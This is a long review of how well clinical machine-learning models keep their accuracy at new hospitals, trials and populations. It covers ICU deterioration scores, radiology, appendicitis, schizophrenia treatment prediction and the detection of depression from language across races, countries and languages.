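| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top are properties of the images rather than the patients. Image size has no bearing on cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, a network could still recover the original size.

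To estimate how much a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could reduce performance, researchers inserted an artificial, perfectly visible marker into the images. They varied how often the marker agreed with the label during training, then reversed the relation in the test images. When the marker had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since few hospitals would have data in which a shortcut is completely reversed.

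G-AUDIT can only check attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues expect that it would have found shortcuts such as watermarks and chest drains, but only if the dataset had a column that records which images have them. Nobody at Mount Sinai had flagged the inverted images. A high score does not prove a fault, because an attribute such as age may be a legitimate risk factor, and a clinician has to decide whether it is. Performance can also differ between groups when the score is low. Skin colour has a utility of zero in the table, yet a model could still do badly on dark skin if it was trained on few examples.

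The method of Modenesi and colleagues complements this by examining the errors of a finished model. They applied it to two chest X-ray classifiers for fluid around the lungs, neither of which had a detectable overall error. In one group of similar images, both overestimated the chance of fluid by 5 to 8 percentage points. Nearly all the images that defined this group were front-to-back views, which staff usually take when a patient cannot stand. This pattern is consistent with the classifiers having learned to treat the view as a sign of illness, though an audit of errors can't establish the cause. The method groups patients by features that predict the outcome. In simulations, it did worse than alternatives at finding errors tied to features that don't predict the outcome.

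## How much accuracy is lost when a model moves to another hospital, clinic or trial?

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models trained to warn staff that an adult in intensive care was about to deteriorate. More than half of the studies predicted death, and most of the others predicted sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or organ failure. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

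In those studies, the AUC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in internal validation. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true average loss is between 0.027 and 0.052 (the 95% credible interval). Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. Almost half of the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05.

A loss of 0.037 in AUC can mean that eight more patients in every 1,000 deteriorate without a warning. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 at the hospital where it was trained, 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, and the hospital sets the threshold so that 10% of the stable patients trigger a false alarm. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the model catches 57 of the 100 patients who deteriorate. With an AUC of 0.813, it would catch 49, for the same 90 false alarms. The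 largest loss in the review would lower an excellent AUC of 0.90 to 0.51, which is about as good as guessing.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the new hospital resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 10%. A hospital that kept the old threshold might get many more or many fewer alarms, and the AUC would not show the difference. Of the 84 studies, 82 reported an AUC, but only about half reported a positive predictive value.

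The studies also drew on a narrow set of hospitals. Of the 84 studies, 70 used data from MIMIC or eICU, two public American databases, and 36 used no other data. In those 36, the "new hospital" was always another part of the same two databases. Only 14 studies used neither database, too few for a reliable comparison, so the average of 0.037 may not hold for a model that moves to a hospital in another country with different record-keeping.

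The average could be too high or too low. Where a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in internal validation. That algorithm usually did best partly by chance, so some of its lead would disappear on any new data, even from the same hospital. On the other hand, nobody knows how the other 488 models would have performed elsewhere. Developers who expect a poor result have little reason to run the test, though the reviewers saw no obvious publication bias.

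The review provides no evidence that predictions of death carry over better than predictions of sepsis or kidney injury. The estimated difference in the change of AUC was −0.003, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.019. One might expect a difference because death means the same thing in every hospital, whereas researchers have to infer sepsis from a combination of measurements and treatments. The review's one cautionary example from practice is a commercial sepsis detection score that performed much worse than expected when independent researchers evaluated it in use.

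### Scans and false alarms

Medical imaging shows a similar average loss. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found only six studies published since 2022 that met their criteria and reported both internal and external results for a diagnostic model on CT or MRI scans. The median loss of AUC was about 0.03. They also cite an earlier, larger review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

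The median of 0.03 leaves out the worst result among the six, because that study did not report an AUC. It tested a model for detecting neck fractures on CT scans. In older trauma patients, sensitivity was 86%, against 85% in the original test, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so the share of patients without a fracture who were wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 30%. If 50 of 1,000 trauma patients had a fracture, there would be 285 false alarms instead of 57, and the chance that a flagged patient had a fracture would fall from 43% to 13%.

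Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in anatomy, or differences in scan quality, may be responsible. The figures are consistent with that. If worn vertebrae look a little like broken ones, the model will give uninjured older patients higher scores, and some will cross a threshold that suited younger people. Most patients with real fractures were already above it.

But the study was small. It compared 50 patients who had a fracture with 50 who did not, so a specificity of 70% means the model correctly classified 35 of the 50 without a fracture, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The reviewers also judged that the way it selected patients carried a high risk of bias. Their general conclusion that specificity falls most when a model moves depends almost entirely on this study. Three others reported specificity at both sites. It rose in two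 and fell by one percentage point in the third.

### Appendicitis in two German hospitals

Averages do not explain why one model holds up and another fails. For that one needs studies that describe the patients and the records at both places, such as the one by Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*. They took models trained on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and applied them to 301 children in Düsseldorf, whose data they had collected in the same format. For a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the results were:

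| Prediction | AUC in Regensburg | AUC in Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the child has appendicitis | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Whether the child has surgery | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Whether the appendicitis is complicated, for example by a perforation | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The children in Düsseldorf and Regensburg differed on most of the recorded variables. Those in Düsseldorf were younger (median age 10.1 years, against 11.5 in Regensburg), and more of them had signs of peritonitis (64% against 38%). The ultrasound examinations also differed, with a visible appendix recorded in 64.5% of the Regensburg children but only 24.3% of the Düsseldorf children. The Düsseldorf records contained nothing about blood flow in the appendix, one of the model's inputs.

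Surgeons in Düsseldorf operated on 80.5% of the children, compared with 38.4% in Regensburg. The AUC for predicting surgery fell least, although this difference should have reduced it most. This may be because a team that operates more readily does so for patients of every kind, which would raise the number of operations without much changing which children are most likely to have one. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the children by risk.

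The difference in surgery may have mattered more for the diagnostic label. When a child had an operation, the diagnosis came from a pathologist's examination of the tissue. Otherwise, the researchers counted the case as appendicitis if either of two clinical scores reached 4 points and the appendix measured at least 6 millimetres across. Those scores and that measurement were also inputs to the model, so in Regensburg, where most children had no operation, a model could reach a high AUC partly by reconstructing the rule behind the label. Most of the Düsseldorf labels came from pathologists and are presumably harder to predict. Some of the apparent loss may therefore arise because the Regensburg AUC of 0.96 was too high. Retraining with most of the Düsseldorf data raised the AUC for diagnosis only from 0.85 to 0.87, which fits this explanation.

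### Heart failure in two Boston hospitals

Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, report a model that lost hardly any accuracy when moved between two hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. It identifies patients with congestive heart failure from doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The study used 1,400 notes from each hospital. A model trained on the Massachusetts General notes had an AUC of 0.927 at Beth Israel. Training at Beth Israel and testing at Massachusetts General gave an AUC of 0.968, the same as in cross-validation on both hospitals together.

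Much of this success comes from the nature of the task. The model recovers a conclusion that a doctor has already written down, and doctors at both hospitals write it in much the same words. Its strongest positive predictors were "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", and its strongest negative ones were "CHF father", "CHF mother" and "no CHF". The label also meant the same thing at both hospitals, because the annotators followed one set of instructions. Five of them read the notes, with relevant keywords highlighted, and recorded whether each note's author affirmed that the patient had heart failure.

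Researchers can use such a model to find thousands of heart-failure patients without reading every record, but it is not evidence that a model could recognise heart failure before a doctor did. Diagnosis codes alone gave an AUC of 0.65 and prescriptions alone gave 0.64, even without a change of hospital.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

Psychiatrists currently have to find out by trial and error which patients will improve on an antipsychotic drug. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, examined whether a model that predicts improvement in one clinical trial can predict it in another.

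The study used five trials chosen to be as comparable as possible. In all of them, patients diagnosed with schizophrenia were randomly assigned to an antipsychotic or a placebo, and staff rated their symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale at the start and after four weeks. Janssen, a drug company, funded all five. The patients were more varied. One trial recruited adults in their first episode of illness, two recruited adults with chronic schizophrenia, one recruited older adults and one teenagers. Of the 1,962 people enrolled at 194 sites on four continents, 1,513 had ratings at both times. The main outcome was remission, which requires all eight core symptoms to be mild or absent. The remission rate ranged from 24% among the older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial.

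The researchers gave the model 217 predictors. These included demographic data, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, measures of movement disorders, blood and urine tests, and the treatment itself, along with terms that allowed a predictor to have a different effect under drug and placebo. The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors, often to zero. They had registered the design in advance, and they tested the model in four ways:

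| Patients in the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients of the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients of another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients of the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.54 means 108 correct predictions among 100 patients who go into remission and 100 who do not, compared with about 100 from guessing. Pooling four trials did not help. The pattern was the same for three other definitions of improvement, and random forests did no better on unseen trials.

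The paper's abstract describes performance in new trials as "no better than chance", and PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reported that the models did not exceed 50% when they moved to another trial. Both statements slightly overstate the failure. The mean was 0.54, and five of the 25 tests on unseen trials were significantly above chance, although the difference hardly matters to a doctor choosing a drug.

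Most of the lost accuracy was due to overfitting. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.12 between the training patients and held-out patients of the same trial, which is not surprising with 217 predictors and, in the trial of older adults, only 99 patients. It fell by a further 0.06 when the models were applied to another trial. Even this second drop may be an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best of 400 settings for each model with the same cross-validation that produced the held-out figure of 0.60, which could have inflated that figure.

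Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' failure in new trials, one of which is that the patients were too different, since a schizophrenia diagnosis covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models carried over poorly even between the most similar trials. They beat chance in three pairs of trials, all involving adults, and did not consistently do so in those pairs when the researchers changed the definition of improvement.

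Alternatively, the trials may not have collected the right data, or enough of it. They recorded little about patients' social circumstances, which helped predict outcomes in earlier work on first episodes of psychosis. The researchers doubt that brain scans or genetic data would do better, and both would be expensive to collect in routine care.

The remaining explanation is that outcomes depend on a trial's context, such as how it recruits patients and which treatment protocol it follows. These are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect. Large companies and contract research organisations ran all five trials, so ordinary clinics probably differ from each other much more than these trials did.

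Chekroud co-founded Spring Health, a company that uses prediction tools to match patients with treatments, and told PsychiatryOnline, "I want these models to succeed." In the same interview, Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors know not to treat as proof that a drug works.

### Too many predictors, or too many differences between trials?

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that 217 predictors may simply have been too many for between 1,032 and 1,414 training patients. Adding predictors usually improves a model at first, but each useless one is another opportunity to fit noise, and past a certain number the accuracy on new patients declines.

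The researchers tested this on 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same data archive, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues had used. They combined the patients from all 18 and drew training and test groups at random, in the same sizes as in the pooled analysis, so that systematic differences between the training trials and the test trial could not affect the results. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo), an elastic net had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.58. When the researchers added 184 simulated predictors unrelated to the outcome, for a total of 217, balanced accuracy fell to 0.54, as in the original study. For random forests, it fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

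This shows that a result of 0.54 can arise without differences between trials, but not that it did. The extra predictors were pure noise by design, whereas a patient's psychiatric history or blood tests may contain some information. Hieronymus and colleagues had chosen their 33 predictors because these had shown promise in previous and preliminary analyses, which gives the shorter list an advantage. For the elastic net, the five original results are compatible with both the version with noise and the version without it. The researchers say they have not ruled out a role for differences between trials.

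Their other results suggest that this role is limited. A combination of five kinds of model reached 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. It reached 0.68 on three further trials without placebo groups. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, accuracy in 16 of them was within the range expected for a random group of patients of the same size. Outcomes were therefore seldom harder to predict in a new trial than for new patients from trials already used in training.

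All the trials tested risperidone or paliperidone, two closely related drugs, so this may not hold more widely. Hieronymus and colleagues regard even 0.68 as far from clinically useful. They add that the models may depend partly on the trivial fact that patients whose symptoms are already close to the threshold for remission are more likely to cross it.

If this is right, the main problem with these models is that their accuracy was low even in the trial they were trained on, where a balanced accuracy of 0.58 or 0.60 would not have justified using them.

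### Predicting a state and predicting a change

Two of Chekroud's co-authors, Alkomiet Hasan and Nikolaos Koutsouleris, later worked on a study with a better result. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The people with established illness were much older on average (41 versus 26), and far fewer of them were in remission after three months (30.5% versus 67.8%).

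The remission model trained on patients with established illness had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 in cross-validation and 0.635 on first-episode patients. The model trained on first-episode patients scored 0.624 in cross-validation and slightly higher, 0.657, on patients with established illness. But models predicting whether symptoms would fall by at least 25% performed poorly within each group and failed when tested on the other.

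A patient's starting severity helps to predict remission in almost any population, because someone with mild symptoms today will probably have mild symptoms in three months, whatever the drug does. It is much less useful for predicting a 25% reduction in symptoms, which depends on how far the patient improves. Coutts and colleagues checked how much of their models' success came from this persistence of symptoms. Their model of total symptom severity, trained on established illness, did much better among people whose symptoms stayed about the same (a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual severity) than among those who got worse (0.13). The corresponding remission model depended less on persistence. It did best among patients of middling initial severity, for whom the starting level is the least informative.

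*Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* describes models trained on STAR*D, a large American study of depression, and tested on CAN-BIND-1, a Canadian one. The models predicted remission about as well on CAN-BIND-1 as in cross-validation, but they predicted response, usually defined as a percentage reduction in symptoms, less well.

Even the remission model of Coutts and colleagues would have needed correction before use. The model trained on patients with established illness overestimated first-episode patients' risk of remaining ill, because remission was more than twice as common among them. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.16 to 0.23.

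Estimating how ill a patient is now is easier than predicting an outcome. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, trained a model on 366 inpatients with depression in Münster and tested it on nine other samples from research studies, hospitals, outpatient clinics and the general population. The model used only five inputs: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood, and bodily complaints. The correlation between estimated and reported severity averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.48 in the general population to 0.73 among inpatients in routine care.

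These results are even more striking because some samples lacked several inputs. The general-population sample had data on only the two personality traits, and the researchers filled in the other three inputs with median values from Münster.

The task was fairly easy, though. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and low mood, so a questionnaire about it overlaps with a depression questionnaire that the same person fills in at about the same time. A correlation also doesn't measure calibration, and would be just as high if the model overestimated everyone's severity by ten points. Richter and colleagues present their result as groundwork for the harder problem of predicting how symptoms respond to treatment.

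Two studies had less favourable results. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* describes models that predict which people at high risk will develop a psychotic disorder. In a second cohort, the models were better than chance but less accurate than in the original cohort, and most were poor at identifying the people who became ill, who were a minority in both cohorts. *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia* reports on a brain-scan classifier with an accuracy of 0.73 in cross-validation but 0.55, not significantly better than chance, on data from another site and scanner. Adapting it using additional scans without diagnoses raised its accuracy to 0.70, which suggests that much of the loss came from differences in the scans rather than in the illness.

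### Differences between groups of patients

Even within the same hospital, a model can be less accurate for a particular group than for the average patient. Among people with established schizophrenia, the remission model of Coutts and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for men and 0.63 for women, who made up only 27% of the sample. It was 0.74 for patients on risperidone and 0.63 for those on perphenazine. The difference between White patients (0.695) and all others (0.667) was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers combined all non-White patients into one group because there were too few Black or Asian patients to analyse separately. They could not make the comparison in the first-episode sample because about 96% of those patients were White.

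Differences among groups may be connected to losses of accuracy between hospitals. Suleman and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray models which found that models relying less on demographic cues kept more of their accuracy in new settings and treated groups more equally. This is what one would expect if race or age serves as a shortcut.

Researchers have rarely tested models of suicide risk at a site other than the one where they were trained. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* cites a review in which most studies of suicide prediction had split a dataset into training and test parts, and none had trained a model at one site and tested it at another. Those studies don't show how accurate the models would be in another health system.

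### Which kinds of prediction carry over?

Random guessing scores 0.5 on both AUC and balanced accuracy, so studies using either measure can be compared by how much of a model's margin above 0.5 remains at a new site. This comparison is crude because the two measures are not interchangeable and the studies differ in size and design.

| Prediction | Measure | At home | Elsewhere | Share of lead kept |
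|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI, from the review by Suleman and colleagues | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Heart failure in doctors' notes, trained at Massachusetts General | AUC | 0.968 (both hospitals) | 0.927 | 91% |
| Appendicitis | AUC | 0.96 | 0.85 | 76% |
| Remission after three months, trained on established schizophrenia | Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.635 | 71% |
| Complicated appendicitis | AUC | 0.90 | 0.75 | 63% |
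| Remission after four weeks, tested in another trial | Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.54 | 40% |

The two models that kept most of their accuracy detect something already in the record, either a tumour on a scan or a diagnosis in a note. Appendicitis is also present when the doctor examines the child, but what enters the record depends on who does the ultrasound and what they write down. Predictions seem to carry over well when the input already contains the answer and both sites record that input in the same way. The brain-scan classifier may have failed only because the sites recorded their scans differently.

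Forecasts are harder, but the intensive-care models lost only a little accuracy on average. Many of them predicted death within days from measurements of patients whose bodies were already failing. The model that predicted improvement over four weeks of antipsychotic treatment had learned little that could apply to another trial, because whatever determines who will improve was mostly missing from its 217 predictors or too weak for it to detect.

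Geographical distance seems to be a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. The remission model of Coutts and colleagues was tested on another continent, on patients who were on average 15 years younger, and kept a larger share of its lead than the complicated appendicitis model did between two German cities.

The depression classifier that the specialist clinic offered to the general practice has the advantage of estimating a present state. But it relies partly on the patient's choice of words and the length of their pauses. The practice can't control how its patients talk about feeling low, even if it copies the clinic's intake form and recording equipment.

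## Do signs of depression in language carry over to other cultures and languages?

The simplest text classifier counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in a person's speech or writing and gives each count a weight. Others count words by category. For example, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used dictionary program, puts "I", "me" and "my" in one category and words such as "bad" and "hate" in another. Newer classifiers use a language model such as BERT, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflects how its words are used together. In each case, training gives weight to whatever distinguished depressed people from others in the training population.

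*Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* summarises earlier reviews' findings, mostly about signs of depression in ordinary text. Depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often, as well as negative words such as "hurt", "tears" and "alone". Some mention their treatment openly ("therapy", "side effects"). The link with pronouns is fairly weak, but researchers have replicated it many times. A meta-analysis cited in the paper suggests that the link is equally strong in speech and writing, and in public and private language.

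Signs of depression in language depend on circumstances. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports them in people's stories about negative events but not positive ones. Mentions of therapy will be rarer among equally ill people in places where few people receive it.

Two groups can differ in how they feel and explain distress, in how they put it into words, and in how they answer the questionnaire that supplies the label. The first two differences change what the records of depressed people look like, P(x | y). The third changes the label y itself, so two equally ill people can receive different labels. A drop in accuracy looks much the same in all three cases, but each would need a different fix.

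### How people feel and explain distress

A depressed patient may see a doctor about pain or tiredness and never mention sadness. *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data* (Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) cites cross-cultural psychiatry research finding that some people play down psychological distress and report bodily symptoms because these are more socially acceptable. Bodily symptoms of depression are common everywhere, but people understand and describe them differently. In Latin American communities, for example, "nervios" (nerves) covers both psychological and bodily complaints, and people who report it often have an anxiety or mood disorder. A classifier trained on patients who said "hopeless" may give a low score to someone who talks about nervios and headaches.

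The same words can also be weaker evidence of illness in one group than in another. Self-criticism is a common feature of depression, but Bucur and colleagues note that people in East Asian settings often see it as a sign of healthy functioning. Such a difference would be concept shift, and adjusting for local prevalence would not fix it.

Stigma affects who seeks help, and therefore who appears in training data collected from clinics. *What Are the Characteristics of User Texts and Behaviors*, a study of Chinese posts about depression, attributes low detection rates partly to stigma, because patients often go to hospital only when they have physical symptoms.

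Chinese people do talk about depression. Tian, Batterham and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Depression Issues on Sina Weibo*, coded 1,000 randomly selected posts about depression from China's largest social media site, and the most common theme was people disclosing their own depression. People who post about depression are not typical of the country, but a social-media classifier would learn from them. Bucur and colleagues give a similar example from Korea, where people are less likely than Americans to share personal information online but often go into more depth when they do. In most of this research, "culture" means a country or a category selected on a form, and either can include people with little in common.

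### How people put distress into words

Some differences are purely grammatical. An English sentence needs a subject, while Romanian and Chinese speakers can leave it out. A Romanian woman who is tired can say "Sunt obosită", where the verb alone means "I am". If the general practice had many Romanian-speaking patients, a classifier that counted first-person pronouns would find few pronouns to count, whether or not the patients were depressed.

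Bucur and colleagues cite studies that found no link between using "I" and depression among speakers of Chinese or Romanian. The Romanian study, *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* (Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues, 2024), compared 62 patients on medication with 43 controls. A sample this small could easily miss a link as weak as the one found in English.

According to research that Bucur and colleagues cite, non-native speakers of English tend to use their first language for intimate disclosures on social media, and those posts contain more negative disclosures than their English ones. A tool that processes only English posts would therefore miss much of what it is supposed to detect.

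The way people write about mental distress varies within English too. Users from the United States, Britain and Canada described distress in more clinical terms than users from India, Malaysia and the Philippines, and Indian users of Reddit focused more on seeking help than on symptoms or diagnoses. What people write about also depends on the website. People writing in Chinese mostly discuss popular culture on Weibo and politics on Twitter, so comparing a Chinese dataset from Weibo with an American one from Twitter would confuse differences between the countries with differences between the platforms.

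### How people answer the questionnaire

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if equally depressed people from different groups tend to give the same answers. *Measurement Invariance in the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression (CES-D) Scale* (Kato, 2021) compared how 1,606 English speakers answered a common depression questionnaire. White Americans and Australians scored lower on its subscales than Indians, Filipinos and Singaporeans, and the gap between White participants and Indians was especially large. The Indian participants may have been more depressed, or they may have answered differently at the same level of depression.

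The distinction can affect how accurate a classifier appears to be. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but one scores two points higher on the PHQ-9 because its members more readily report tiredness and poor sleep. With the usual cut-off of 10, people in that group who would otherwise have scored 8 or 9 are labelled "depressed". A classifier trained on the other group would appear to miss them, even if the signs of depression in language were identical in both groups. In the study of pregnant women by Wiley and colleagues, described earlier, a model's AUC did depend on the questionnaire.

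### Black and White Americans on Facebook

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White Americans who shared a language and a platform. The 868 adult participants, half from each group, had completed the PHQ-9 and agreed to share their Facebook posts. The researchers matched the groups on age and gender. The groups also wrote similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

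White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black participants' use of "I" did not change with severity. Black participants used the word more overall, and their usage varied from person to person about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing association.

The researchers also looked at 23 topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) that expressed negative emotion and were linked to depression in the whole sample. Five of them were linked to depression only among White participants. These concerned not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, anxiety about being an outsider, and despair. For the other 18, the researchers found no significant difference between races, though they could have missed a modest one.

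Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from one group's posts and tested them on held-out people from both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model trained on | Features | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | Words, LIWC categories and topics | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | Words, LIWC categories and topics | 0.204 | 0.126 |
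| White participants | BERT | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| Black participants | BERT | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores when the correlation was 0.392, and less than 2% when it was 0.132.

Training on Black participants made no difference to how well the model worked for them (0.126 against 0.132), so underrepresentation in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failure of the model trained on White participants. A much larger sample might still reveal weaker signs of depression, but the same amount of text was enough to find useful ones among White participants.

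Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, thinks the results are doubtful because the models trained on Black participants did better on White participants, whereas models normally do best on people like those they were trained on. But this could happen if the two groups share some signs of depression and these are weaker among Black participants. A model that learned the shared signs imperfectly would then predict better among White participants, whose signs are stronger. With about 434 people in each test, the difference between 0.204 and 0.126 could also be due to chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between 0.392 and 0.132.

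Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or that it shows in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. Wang considers the first suggestion premature, because the researchers used BERT's output as it was, and training BERT further on the task usually works better. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that because Facebook posts are public, people who face prejudice may discuss mental illness only in private. De Freitas also points out that Black Americans differ greatly among themselves in education, income and cultural identity.

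The study contains no private conversations, so it cannot answer the objection about public posts.

The questionnaire is a less likely explanation. Rai and colleagues cite two studies that found the PHQ-9 measures depression the same way across racial groups in the United States. But their claim that matching rules out other explanations goes too far, because they matched people only on age and gender. Differences in income, education or use of Facebook could account for part of the result.

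### Twitter users in seven countries

Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested depression classifiers on people in seven countries who tweeted mainly in English. They trained the classifiers on two existing collections of tweets, CLPsych (327 depressed users and 570 controls) and Multi-Task Learning, or MTL (1,520 of each). In both, the depressed users were people who had written that they had been diagnosed with depression.

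To find test users, the researchers searched geotagged tweets from 2015 to 2022 for phrases such as "I'm depressed" and "I want to hurt myself", which produced 16,112 candidates. Human raters reviewed 1,556 of them and judged 267 disclosures to be genuine. Of these users, 140 lived in the Global North (the United States, Britain and Australia) and 127 in the Global South (the Philippines, South Africa, India and Nigeria). The researchers added 264 control users from the same countries and removed the disclosure phrases from the text. The labels are based on public statements rather than clinical diagnoses, so they have the weaknesses described earlier.

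They compared logistic regression on word counts with MentalLongformer, a language model adapted to text about mental health. On held-out users from the training collections, F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. In the new test, the results were lower (North / South):

| Model | Training data | Sensitivity | F1 | Balanced accuracy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | CLPsych | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
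| Logistic regression | MTL | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| MentalLongformer | CLPsych | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| MentalLongformer | MTL | 0.90 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.62 |

Ali and colleagues report sensitivity and F1. The balanced accuracies were calculated from those figures, assuming the controls were split between the regions in the same proportion as the depressed users.

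Every model had a lower sensitivity and F1 in the South than in the North, and MentalLongformer trained on MTL had the highest F1 in both regions. But it reached a sensitivity of 0.90 in the North by flagging most people, including about 105 of roughly 140 controls. Its F1 there was 0.68, and flagging everyone would have given 0.67. Its balanced accuracy was no better in the North than in the South. It flagged fewer depressed users and fewer controls in the South, so a lower threshold there might have found more depressed users but also raised more false alarms.

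The models trained on CLPsych suffered a loss that no threshold is likely to repair. They separated depressed users from controls moderately well in the North and only slightly better than chance in the South. (The regional figures for logistic regression trained on CLPsych do not match the paper's results by country, which imply sensitivities of about 0.55 and 0.33. The estimated balanced accuracies hardly change.)

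The regional averages also hide differences between countries. MentalLongformer trained on MTL detected about 13 of the 19 depressed users in India but only 18 of the 58 in the Philippines. These samples are small. Nigeria had only 15 depressed users, so classifying one of them differently would change the sensitivity there by almost 7 percentage points. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between countries within either region.

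Part of the gap may come from posts that mix English with another language. Some got past Twitter's language detector, and the researchers found them among users in the South but not in the North. Users also wrote about different things, with "God" and "life" among the most common words in Nigeria and India, and "work" and "day" among the most common in the North.

The way the researchers found depressed users probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. Everyone in the test had announced their distress publicly, in English, using one of a fixed set of phrases, so the test left out anyone who wrote only about exhaustion or headaches. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that people in other countries may use different phrases.

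### Which languages have data

Developers who want to train on local data often have little to choose from. Bucur and colleagues found 108 social-media datasets covering 25 languages besides English. Chinese appears in 25 of them, Arabic in 11 and Spanish in 10. Depression is the most common subject, but the survey lists no depression data for Dutch, Hebrew, Hindi, Turkish or Cantonese. Only 23 of the datasets are free for anyone to download, and more than half come from papers that give no information about access.

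The labels are also often uncertain. Annotators labeled most of the datasets by hand, but some papers do not report who the annotators were or what guidelines they followed. Other datasets rely on people disclosing their own diagnosis, which works worst where stigma makes people reluctant to do so.

Data from other sources is even less varied. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, reviewed 45 collections of text such as interviews, clinical notes and essays. English accounts for 62.2% of them and Chinese for 17.8%. Depression appears in 33, anxiety in 12 and suicide in 11. Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, list 89 clinical datasets, including speech, video and brain recordings. More than half come from the United States or China, and none come from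 India or any African country.

### Translating the data

A developer without local data can translate English training data into the patients' language, or translate the patients' words into English for an existing model. Both methods preserve much of the content. For example, a sentence about lying awake all night is still about sleeplessness in Greek, so its label still applies. Researchers have used translation to build training data for Greek and several Indian languages.

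Translation does not change the training population. English posts translated into Greek still reflect how the people who wrote them in English explain distress and disclose it. A model trained on them could handle Greek grammar perfectly and still miss what Greek patients tend to say.

Translation into English can also remove signs of depression. A Romanian speaker can say "Sunt obosită" or, with more emphasis on herself, "Eu sunt obosită". Both become "I am tired" in English, so a model can't detect whether she chose to use the pronoun. The Spanish "nervios" becomes "nerves", which a model trained on English is unlikely to associate with depression.

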